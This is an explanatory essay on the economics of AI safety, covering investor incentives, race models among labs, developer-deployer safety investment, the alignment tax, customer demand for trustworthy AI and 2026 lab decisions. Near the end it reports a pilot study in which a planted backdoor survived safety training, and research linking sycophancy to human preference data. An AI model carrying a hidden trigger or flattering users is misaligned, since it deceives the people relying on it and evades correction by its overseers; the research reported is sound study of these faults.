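Suppose the company has a 10% chance of getting rich, in which case it pays an investor 8 for every 1 invested. Under its ordinary plan, there is a 90% chance that it just fails and the investor gets nothing. The average return is 0.8 for every 1 invested, so the investor does better to keep the money.

The company then finds a dangerous plan with the same 10% chance of riches, but now every failure destroys the value of money. A selfish investor only needs to consider the cases where money still has value, and in all of them the company has succeeded. In those cases an investment of 1 becomes 8, while 1 left in the bank is still 1. So an investor who turned down the ordinary plan accepts the dangerous one, even though it differs only by adding a 90% chance of catastrophe.

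If *r* is the chance of riches, *f* the chance of plain failure and *R* the payout, the investor compares *rR*/(*r* + *f*) with what the money would earn elsewhere. That expression equals 0.8 for the ordinary plan and 8 for the dangerous one. Converting only 20 of the 90 percentage points of failure into catastrophe raises it to 1, and converting any more makes the shares worth buying.

The same arithmetic can make safety bad for the share price. Suppose the company could use a friendly AGI framework, a ready-made design for keeping an AGI beneficial, that turned the dangerous plan's catastrophes into plain failures. The score would drop from 8 back to 0.8 and the investors would leave. Miller concludes that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with such a framework. He allows an exception for a framework that makes plain failure less likely and doesn't guarantee that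 any foom the company chose to cause would be a utopia. He probably includes the second condition because a company that could guarantee a utopia might prefer it to profits, which would make its shares worthless.

### One refusal among many

Miller compares the investor to someone betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth, who can safely stake everything because losing would mean the world had ended anyway. Declining that bet would not stop the asteroid, whereas investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project and urge others to refuse too, as interviewer Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*.

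Miller used a story about a mine to explain why investors might fund AI they think could be catastrophic. The mine contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster able to destroy civilisation. If one investor declines, the mining company can raise the money from others, some of whom don't believe in the monster. If the company can't raise the money, someone else will eventually dig, possibly a government that wants the metal for weapons. The investor bears the risk either way, so they might as well share the profit.

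So a selfish investor should ask how much her refusal lowers the chance of catastrophe. Let *d* be the chance that her refusal stops the dangerous plan altogether. If she invests 1, she gets 0.8 on average. If she refuses, her 1 keeps its value only if the project stops or succeeds without her, so it is worth 0.1 + 0.9*d* on average. Counting only money, she should invest unless *d* is above 78%.

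The answer changes a good deal once she counts the value of her own life. If every foom is deadly and she values staying alive at 1,000 times her stake, she should refuse whenever *d* is above about 1 in 1,300. Someone who supplies a tenth of the company's funds could easily have that much influence, but someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund almost certainly doesn't.

Refusing to invest is a public good, like the bystanders' payments to switch off a harmful system. An investor who cared about strangers would refuse at a much lower *d*, but Miller doubts that small investors will think this way. He writes that those who tried to change the odds of a utopian foom would in effect be accepting Pascal's Wager, acting on a tiny chance of a vast reward.

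### One company or a whole industry

In a comment printed with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted the logic but called the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller imagines a single public company that develops the whole system in one step, too quickly for anyone to react. Hanson expects an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product and each innovation adds a little to it. One firm's failure would then be unlikely to transform the world suddenly.

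Hanson also thought a private company was more likely than a public one to attempt something so ambitious. He noted that 83.2% of private firms in the US are managed by a controlling shareholder. That person would probably take account of the cases in which money becomes worthless, which a public company's share price doesn't reflect. This answers only part of Miller's argument, because a controlling owner who stops her own company's project still can't stop a rival's.

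In the MIRI interview, Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a foom sufficiently improbable. He saw a significant chance of one, largely because of Yudkowsky's arguments. In a foom, a human-level AI might write an improved copy of itself, test it, hand over to it if it was smarter, and repeat this until it was vastly more intelligent, all within days. Miller agreed that this would be a sharp break from every past technology. In *Miller’s Singularity Rising*, a blog post about Miller's book, Hanson remained unconvinced. Miller had argued, for example, that an AI could use materials and structures that evolution couldn't. Hanson didn't see how that would let one AI become more powerful than the rest of the world combined within weeks.

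Hanson was right about the number of firms. Several companies now compete at the frontier, and they improve their models in steps. But the argument about refusal depends on a catastrophe that also harms the people who stayed out, not on a single company or a leap that takes days. More recent models keep that premise but replace Miller's single company with a race.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

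In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, which they call "doom".

Since the risk rises as more firms join, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the market is below a critical size. Firms still race above that size, even though achieving AGI then has negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained why in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

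To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. If the risk of doom is 40%, achieving AGI is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If new entrants push the risk up to 60%, it is worth 40 − 60 = −20, and the market has passed its critical size. A firm that could call off the whole race would do so and get 0. But a firm that drops out alone gets −60, because its rivals carry on. If it stays in as one of five equal firms, it gets 40/5 − 60 = −52. All five therefore stay in a race that each would rather end.

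The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the risk of doom, because developers can do more safety work alongside their work on capabilities. Above the critical size, it raises the risk. A likely reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends part of the extra money on making its own AGI safe, while a firm that would prefer nobody to build AGI sees its rivals' dangerous AGI coming closer. Continuing the race is then worth less to that firm, so building AGI first looks better by comparison. Jensen and colleagues also found that cheaper compute can either help or hurt, but in their model the effect depended on how hard safety becomes as performance improves.

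A tax on compute could therefore increase safety in a crowded market but reduce it in a concentrated one. In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. The remaining companies would welcome such a policy, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

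If one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. For the same reason, it is in firms' own interest to ask for rules that bind the whole industry. A developer that warns of catastrophe and calls for regulation while spending billions on AI may therefore be sincere.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare under some conditions. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. But the project would also add a competitor, which normally makes this race riskier. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious, which might be difficult for a government that feared a foreign rival.

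### The boldest developer sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player exceeds an unknown limit, everyone is destroyed, so the risk depends only on the loosest choice. If no catastrophe happens, a player with looseness *x* wins a prize with probability *x*^α divided by the sum of all players' *x*^α.

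A player that is stricter about safety than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning and makes nobody safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore adopt the same level of looseness, which is set by the one that values winning most. Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who had to consider whether an atomic bomb might set off a reaction that would end life on Earth. Compton at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any such chance, but later accepted a chance of just under three in a million. In the model, a player with such a low tolerance for risk still takes whatever risk its boldest rival will take.

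Let *v* be the value of winning, measured against a loss of 1 from catastrophe, and let *N* be the number of players. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest risk that can last in equilibrium is

α*v*(*N* − 1) / (α*v*(*N* − 1) + *N*² + *Nv*).

When *v* is 0.1, a player would accept at most a 9% risk of catastrophe in exchange for otherwise certain victory. The exponent α measures how much strength matters. A player that is 10% stronger than a single rival wins 57% of the time if α is 3 and 95% of the time if α is 30. The formula then gives these risks:

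| Players | Risk of catastrophe if α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

With two players and an α of 30, each takes a 42% risk for an even chance at the prize, though it wouldn't accept a 10% risk to win the prize for certain. These are the best equilibria. Complete recklessness is always another, because a player gains nothing from restraint if its rival shows none.

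Two players are the worst case because slightly reducing safety is more likely to put a developer ahead of one rival than ahead of nine. A single developer, with no rival to beat, would choose a higher level of safety. In the 2026 model, by contrast, each new firm takes a share of a fixed pool of resources, so every firm has less to devote to safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models AI development when each new lab brings its own compute. If every lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the prize gives each lab the strongest incentive to move fast when there are three labs. The incentive weakens beyond that, so each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in all the calculated cases, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a disaster. A regulator considering a merger between AI companies would need to know whether it would pool scarce compute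 or just remove a rival.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a stronger claim, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AGI is safe. With probability *q* it isn't, and both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are:

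leader: (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* − *I*

follower: −*qD*

The expected loss *qD* appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *q* is 20% and *D* is 400. The leader gets −10 and the follower gets −80, so each player wants to lead even though the leader expects a loss. If *D* is 4,000, the payoffs are −730 and −800, and leading is still better by 70. The paper uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a player deploys despite expecting to lose. This range runs from 12.5 to 112.5 when *D* is 400, and from 12.5 to 1,012.5 when *D* is 4,000. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait for a prize of at least 212.5 when *D* is 400. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds back survives, so the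 threat of a more destructive war deters better.

A player that thinks itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 110 when *D* is 400, and to 470 when *D* is 4,000. The worse such a player thinks a catastrophe would be, the faster it wants to go. If each player thinks it is the safer one, both speed up, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

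The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. In the example with *D* = 400, the follower would have to receive 47% of it for the players to wait as long as the planner would. The second is a liability that falls only on the leader, which would have to be twice *D*. According to the paper, nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin, but smaller amounts would still help.

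The cancellation depends on an assumption about the follower. Its payoff of −*qD* supposes that if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AGI at once. Suppose instead that the rival does so only with probability *h*, and that both get 0 if nobody deploys. Leading is then better only if

(1 − *q*)*V* − *I* > (1 − *h*)*qD*.

Now the size of the catastrophe matters again. When *D* is 400, a player should deploy if it thinks the rival is more than 12.5% likely to go ahead. When *D* is 4,000, that threshold rises to 91%. The catastrophe cancels out only if *h* is exactly 1. The player faces the same kind of choice as Miller's investor, since 1 − *h* is the chance that holding back prevents the disaster.

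*Strategic Preemption* explicitly treats a rival's acceleration as the default. It contrasts its result with a 2025 model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND, a US research organisation, in which the players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Strategic Preemption* also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, wouldn't slow a race by itself. If *h* is below 1, a warning shot could slow the race, both by raising players' estimates of *D* and by making each player expect the other to hesitate.

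### How much the prize for winning matters

All of these races offer a large reward for coming first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of the danger comes from that reward. It models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it assumes that this period lasts 18 months if the labs race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months.

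Two forces make the labs go faster than the common rule. Speed improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The model can switch off either force:

| Forces at work | Share of compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and uncounted hazard | 50% | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
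| Uncounted hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize from the full race closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. Removing it after the other force is already gone closes only 39%, because the two forces multiply each other. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The paper assumes how fast labs race and works out how much the prize would have to matter to make them do so, so these figures don't measure the real market.

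A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55%, which is well short of winner-takes-all. If a head start were half as valuable, perhaps because customers switched easily to a better model released later, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 49%.

In the extreme case, where every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, each lab's research would add to a risk they all share, and the labs would choose the same pace that a common rule would set. Real open-source releases are far from this because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

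### Whether others would go ahead anyway

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, *h* depends partly on a firm's own choice.

In the three-lab model, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two carry on but reduce their own research from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. One lab's decision therefore lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, though this is only 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Miller's claim that a refusal hardly changes the risk isn't true of a leading lab in this model, though it may be true of a small shareholder.

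The lab would still be reluctant to hold back. The model's formulas imply that its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%, and that its overall payoff would fall by about a fifth even after counting its better odds of survival. "Others will go ahead anyway" would be a poor excuse for this lab. It could more honestly say that restraint lowers its own payoff and that most of the benefit goes to other people.

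### Promises to wait

A lab gives up a lot by slowing down alone, so labs might promise to slow down together. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, such a voluntary promise fails because each lab would gain by going faster than the agreed pace.

The paper applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

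Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every lab in the model had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would respond by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%. If they spent the same share on safety but kept to a common pace, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

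Voluntary promises fail in the model partly because each lab chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it can't punish a rival that cheats. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that can watch and respond to each other can hold back without a binding agreement if the hazard is high enough. Polborn notes that if his players chose in sequence instead of all at once, only the least reckless equilibrium would survive, because each player would see the others' restraint before deciding whether to match it.

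## When customers pay for safer AI

In most of the race models, safety is only a cost. But developers also have to sell their AI, and customers want systems that follow instructions and don't get them into trouble. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency may lose sales, damage its reputation or be fined, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

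Investors appear to care about these failures too. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. The loss falls first on the company that offered the service, which often didn't train the model. How much of the loss reaches the model's developer depends on its contract with that company.

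### One developer and several deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing deployers. Only the deployers lose money when the AI misbehaves. The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting training data that teaches its model not to give unqualified advice.
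2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/*n*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *n* is the amount of effective safety data. The rest is a penalty for imperfect training. Its size depends on *b*, and β measures how quickly it shrinks as data accumulates. If *b* is 1 and β is 0.5, raising *n* from 100 to 400 cuts the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05. Halving it again would take 1,600.

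A deployer's own data counts in full because it fits the deployer's business. The developer's data is less relevant, so Tsoy raises its quantity to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples count as much as 100 of a deployer's own, though the developer's examples benefit every deployer at once.

A deployer adds data until the next example would cost more than it saves. Suppose that point is *n* = 100. If the developer has already supplied the equivalent of 40, each deployer adds 60. If the developer has supplied 100 or more, the deployers add nothing. A modest effort by the developer therefore saves the deployers money without making their products safer.

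Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A deployer with a safer system has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. With two deployers whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that for each unit of profit one gains from lower costs, the other loses 0.40. The industry gains 0.60, but the deployer bases its investment on the full unit. With five deployers, the other four lose a total of 0.73, and each deployer aims for about 2.4 times as much safety data as would be best for the industry.

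Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds the value consumers get from the products. By that measure, the two deployers in the example invest too little and the five too much. But market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so even the five might be investing too little for society. More competition also reduces profits, which weakens the incentive to invest. Each of the five aims for about a quarter less safety data than each of the two.

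The developer may invest too little because it pays for its data before negotiating fees and then has to share the gains. Suppose it serves five deployers, and its data costs 1 per example while theirs costs 10 per example. If the two sides split the gains equally through a flat subscription fee, the developer collects 156 examples, which are worth 12.5 of a deployer's own. The industry would do best with 625 examples, worth 25. The extra 469 examples would cost the developer 469 and save the five deployers 625 in total, but the developer would receive only half of that saving.

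In this example, the developer's underinvestment wastes money but leaves the products equally safe, because the deployers make up the difference. When deployers rely entirely on the developer's data, underinvestment can make the products less safe. The developer in the example would invest only about half as much if it charged for each token (a small chunk of text that a language model processes) instead of charging a flat subscription.

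A government could set a minimum safety level for the deployers' products. A minimum of 80 would change nothing, since the deployers already reach 100. A minimum of 150 would raise safety to 150, and Tsoy proves that the developer would not respond by investing less. If the government instead required a minimum of 625 examples for the developer's model, the industry would save money, but total safety would stay at 100 because the deployers would add less. Only a minimum above 10,000 examples would raise safety. Very strict rules could make the arrangement unprofitable, so that deployers give up on AI or the developer leaves the market.

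Tsoy states that the model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, which is a serious restriction. Companies can learn from frequent mistakes, and they lose something each time. A catastrophe might come without earlier accidents to learn from, and no fine or lost sale could match the damage. Even for ordinary errors, deployers respond only to harm that costs them money, so the model mostly explains direct alignment rather than social alignment.

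### How a weak safety rule can backfire

The reassuring result about minimum safety levels conflicts with an earlier model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak rule that applies only to deployers can make AI less safe. In the simplest version, a developer raises its model's safety from 0 to *s*₀, and a single deployer then raises it to *s*₁. Revenue equals *s*₁, because customers pay for safety. The developer's cost is *s*₀² and the deployer's is (*s*₁ − *s*₀)², so each improvement costs more than the last.

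Suppose the companies agree to split the revenue equally. With no rules, the developer stops at 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25. If a regulator then requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, safety falls:

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
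| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to the safety of whatever it receives, so the developer's work makes the final product safer and brings in revenue. With the rule, the deployer has to raise safety to 0.49 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer can leave all the work to the deployer and still collect half the revenue. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to that minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

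Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off, as the last row of the table illustrates. Each company would gain if both invested more, but without a rule, neither can trust the other to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies openly call for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the different results to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems to be decisive. Laufer's developer agrees on its share before it invests, so it loses nothing by leaving the deployer with higher costs. Tsoy's developer bargains after investing, and a deployer facing higher costs will pay a lower fee.

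The problem in the table's example disappears if the timing changes. Suppose the two companies have the same costs but negotiate a flat fee after the developer has invested, splitting the remaining gains equally. The developer again chooses 0.25, while the deployer adds 0.5 because it now keeps all the revenue from further improvements. Total safety is then 0.75, and no minimum below that level would reduce it. A regulator who wants to know whether a weak rule will backfire should therefore look at the contracts. A long-term agreement to share revenue is closer to Laufer's model, while a price that the developer sets for each new AI model is probably closer to Tsoy's.

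### Paying for alignment that the customer can't see

Both models assume the companies know how safe the AI is. *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) considers a user who may not know. The user is the principal and the developer is the agent. The developer can put high or low effort into making the system follow ethical principles. High effort costs more but makes a good result more likely.

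If the user can observe the developer's effort, she can specify it in the contract and pay a fixed price that covers the developer's cost. If she can't, a developer on a fixed price would choose low effort. Yoo and Giannetti show that if the developer cares only about its average profit, a contract can solve this problem by giving the developer the full value of the result in exchange for a fixed payment to the user.

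Suppose a good result is worth 100 and a bad one is worth nothing. High effort costs 20 and gives an 80% chance of a good result, while low effort costs 5 and gives a 50% chance. The developer keeps the value of the result and pays the user 60. On average, it breaks even with high effort (80 − 60 − 20 = 0) and loses 15 with low effort (50 − 60 − 5 = −15), so it chooses high effort. The user gets 60 whether the result is good or bad, the same amount she would have got if she could watch the developer work.

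The contract puts all the risk on the developer, which loses 80 when a well-made system happens to fail. A developer that dislikes risk would want compensation for this, so the user would then pay more because the developer's effort is hidden. The user and the developer must also be able to measure the result. That may be possible for a system that processes insurance claims, but it is much harder for one whose faults might take years to appear.

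Yoo and Giannetti also argue that users share responsibility for using AI ethically, by monitoring it and correcting biased decisions. Their contract gives users little reason to do that, because the user gets 60 whatever happens. And if the system harms bystanders, neither party to the contract has to pay for the harm.

### How much performance alignment costs

A customer who wants a safe system may still refuse to buy it if safety training has made it less useful. Researchers usually measure this loss of usefulness, which is part of the alignment tax, by testing a model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after training from the score before, so the tax is negative if the model improves. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures only reasoning and records a tax of zero if the model gets better at it. An average under that definition could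 never show a benefit, even if most of the models improved.

Two surveys differ on whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The survey describes an experiment with two safety datasets, in which the one that produced better safety also produced a larger loss of general ability. Newer training methods reduced the loss to a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but doesn't justify assuming that one must come at the expense of the other.

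Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less capable, but improved the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

The paper also measures how the compute needed for alignment grows with model size. In its analysis of public data on small text classifiers, the compute needed to make them resist attacks grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is model size. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much compute for this, so safety would take up a smaller share of a budget that grew in proportion to model size.

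In a pilot study on Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effect of model size on the compute needed for correction depended on the fault. Correcting false answers took roughly the same compute at every size. Correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed took about three times as much compute for each tenfold increase in size, though the growth was steeper among the larger models. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was nearly eight times as much for each tenfold increase, but it was too uncertain to show whether safety would take a shrinking share of the budget.

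In the pilot, the researchers also planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour set off by a secret trigger. Training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but otherwise it survived at four of the five model sizes. A developer could therefore report a low alignment tax simply because its training had missed the fault. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* makes no claim about today's most advanced models.

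*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. The study compared four models with versions of the same models whose tendency to refuse requests had been largely removed. It used requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful.

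Refusals explained most of this loss on the hardest set of requests, but much less of it on the other two. Often both versions answered, and the safety-trained one gave less practical or less complete advice. A company that only counted refusals would miss these weaker answers. Yoon and colleagues chose requests likely to trigger a model's safety training, so the loss in everyday use is probably smaller.

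### What buyers are willing to pay for

Recent studies of willingness to pay mostly concern privacy and trust, which are only rough guides to the demand for alignment. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price, advertising and data handling. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop people at the company from reading their conversations, more than they would pay to keep the conversations out of AI training. Nobody had to spend any money, so the true figure could be lower.

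The same survey suggests that an assistant needs more than trust to attract the most users. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users, and Claude for 7%. Of the people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that users learn to trust Claude through experience, but some of the difference may be due to people choosing an assistant they already trust.

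Other experiments find a demand for privacy. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) report that privacy affected 1,989 Americans' interest in using AI for purposes ranging from office work to romance. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people who chose a personalised AI service offered more than the theoretically optimal price for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. The paper notes that real labels may not offer such certainty. A guarantee that an AI system is aligned would be even harder to provide.

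Trust in AI seems to affect whether people will pay for it more than how much they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a one-unit increase in trust was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI service. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relationship with the amount. A reputation for safety might therefore bring a company more customers without letting it charge each of them more. Bad advice could do a lot of damage in mental health and emotional support, yet the typical amount people would pay was lowest there, at $2 a month compared with $8.99 for help at work.

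Even customers who would pay for alignment may not be able to recognise it. Suppose a safe system is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 8 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 4 and costs 2. If half the systems are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most 7. Sellers of safe systems would lose money and leave, and the price would fall to 4. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Independent tests and consulting several AI systems could help, but both work best for faults that show up in ordinary use.

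### Safety methods that pay for themselves

Some safety methods may avoid these problems by making the product better straight away. Supporters call them "alignment windfalls". Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example, because it made language models less offensive and much better at following instructions. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might also help engineers find bugs. A research assistant that breaks a question into small parts lets users check each step, which makes it more trustworthy and more useful to scientists.

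A company in a close race can adopt a windfall without falling behind. No regulator has to require this, and the company's rivals have the same reason to do it. Companies may still miss profitable windfalls, because young companies often plan only a few months ahead and those that discover a good method may keep it secret. Public research could therefore find windfalls earlier and spread them further.

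Windfalls may still leave the most important safety work undone. Suppose a system causes 15 units of harm to bystanders, and its developer can choose between two safety methods that each cost 4. The first raises revenue by 6 and reduces the harm to 12. The second raises revenue by 1 and reduces the harm to 3. The developer would gain 2 from the first method and lose 3 on the second, so it chooses the first. When the reduced harm to bystanders is included, the first method is worth 5 to society and the second is worth 9.

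Customers can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites research that found sycophancy in many AI assistants and linked it to the human preference data used in training. People like being told they are right, so training on their judgements can make a model more popular but less honest.

A safety method that also makes AI more capable and easier to sell could make the race to build AI more dangerous, because it may bring in more investment and speed up the development of systems that need much stronger safeguards.

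## What developers have done under commercial pressure

Developers in the race models cut back on safety to keep up with rivals, while those in the models with customers pay for the kind of safety that buyers notice. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed AI systems they could have sold, but reviewers also found that both had weakened earlier promises to pause.

### Products held back

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their systems first. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended this decision and eight others that he said had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had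 stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Amodei, whose company developed the model, wrote in a June essay that it had revealed real risks to cybersecurity, including possible disruption of the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

A company interested only in profit might still have waited. An attack that used Mythos could have hit Anthropic's own customers and led to lawsuits or new regulation, and a model too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity. Anthropic could also keep using the model itself. By August, its staff relied "heavily" on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the race models, a developer wins by doing faster research, and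 withholding a product slows research only by reducing revenue. (Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 either, but it described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so this is weak evidence of restraint.)

Once the models were on sale, customers complained that they cost too much and refused requests too readily. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded with updated versions. This fits the prediction that buyers reward safety only while it doesn't inconvenience them.

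OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, initially limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI framework in which a critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard. The release fits that rule only if OpenAI's safeguards reached the standard within a few weeks.

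### A delay in training

Delaying training is a more direct sacrifice in a race because it slows the research itself. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision.

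Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. But part of the delay would make sense even if Anthropic ignored harm to outsiders, because the weights are among its most valuable property and customers want a model that follows instructions.

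Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut only eleven days earlier, and the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

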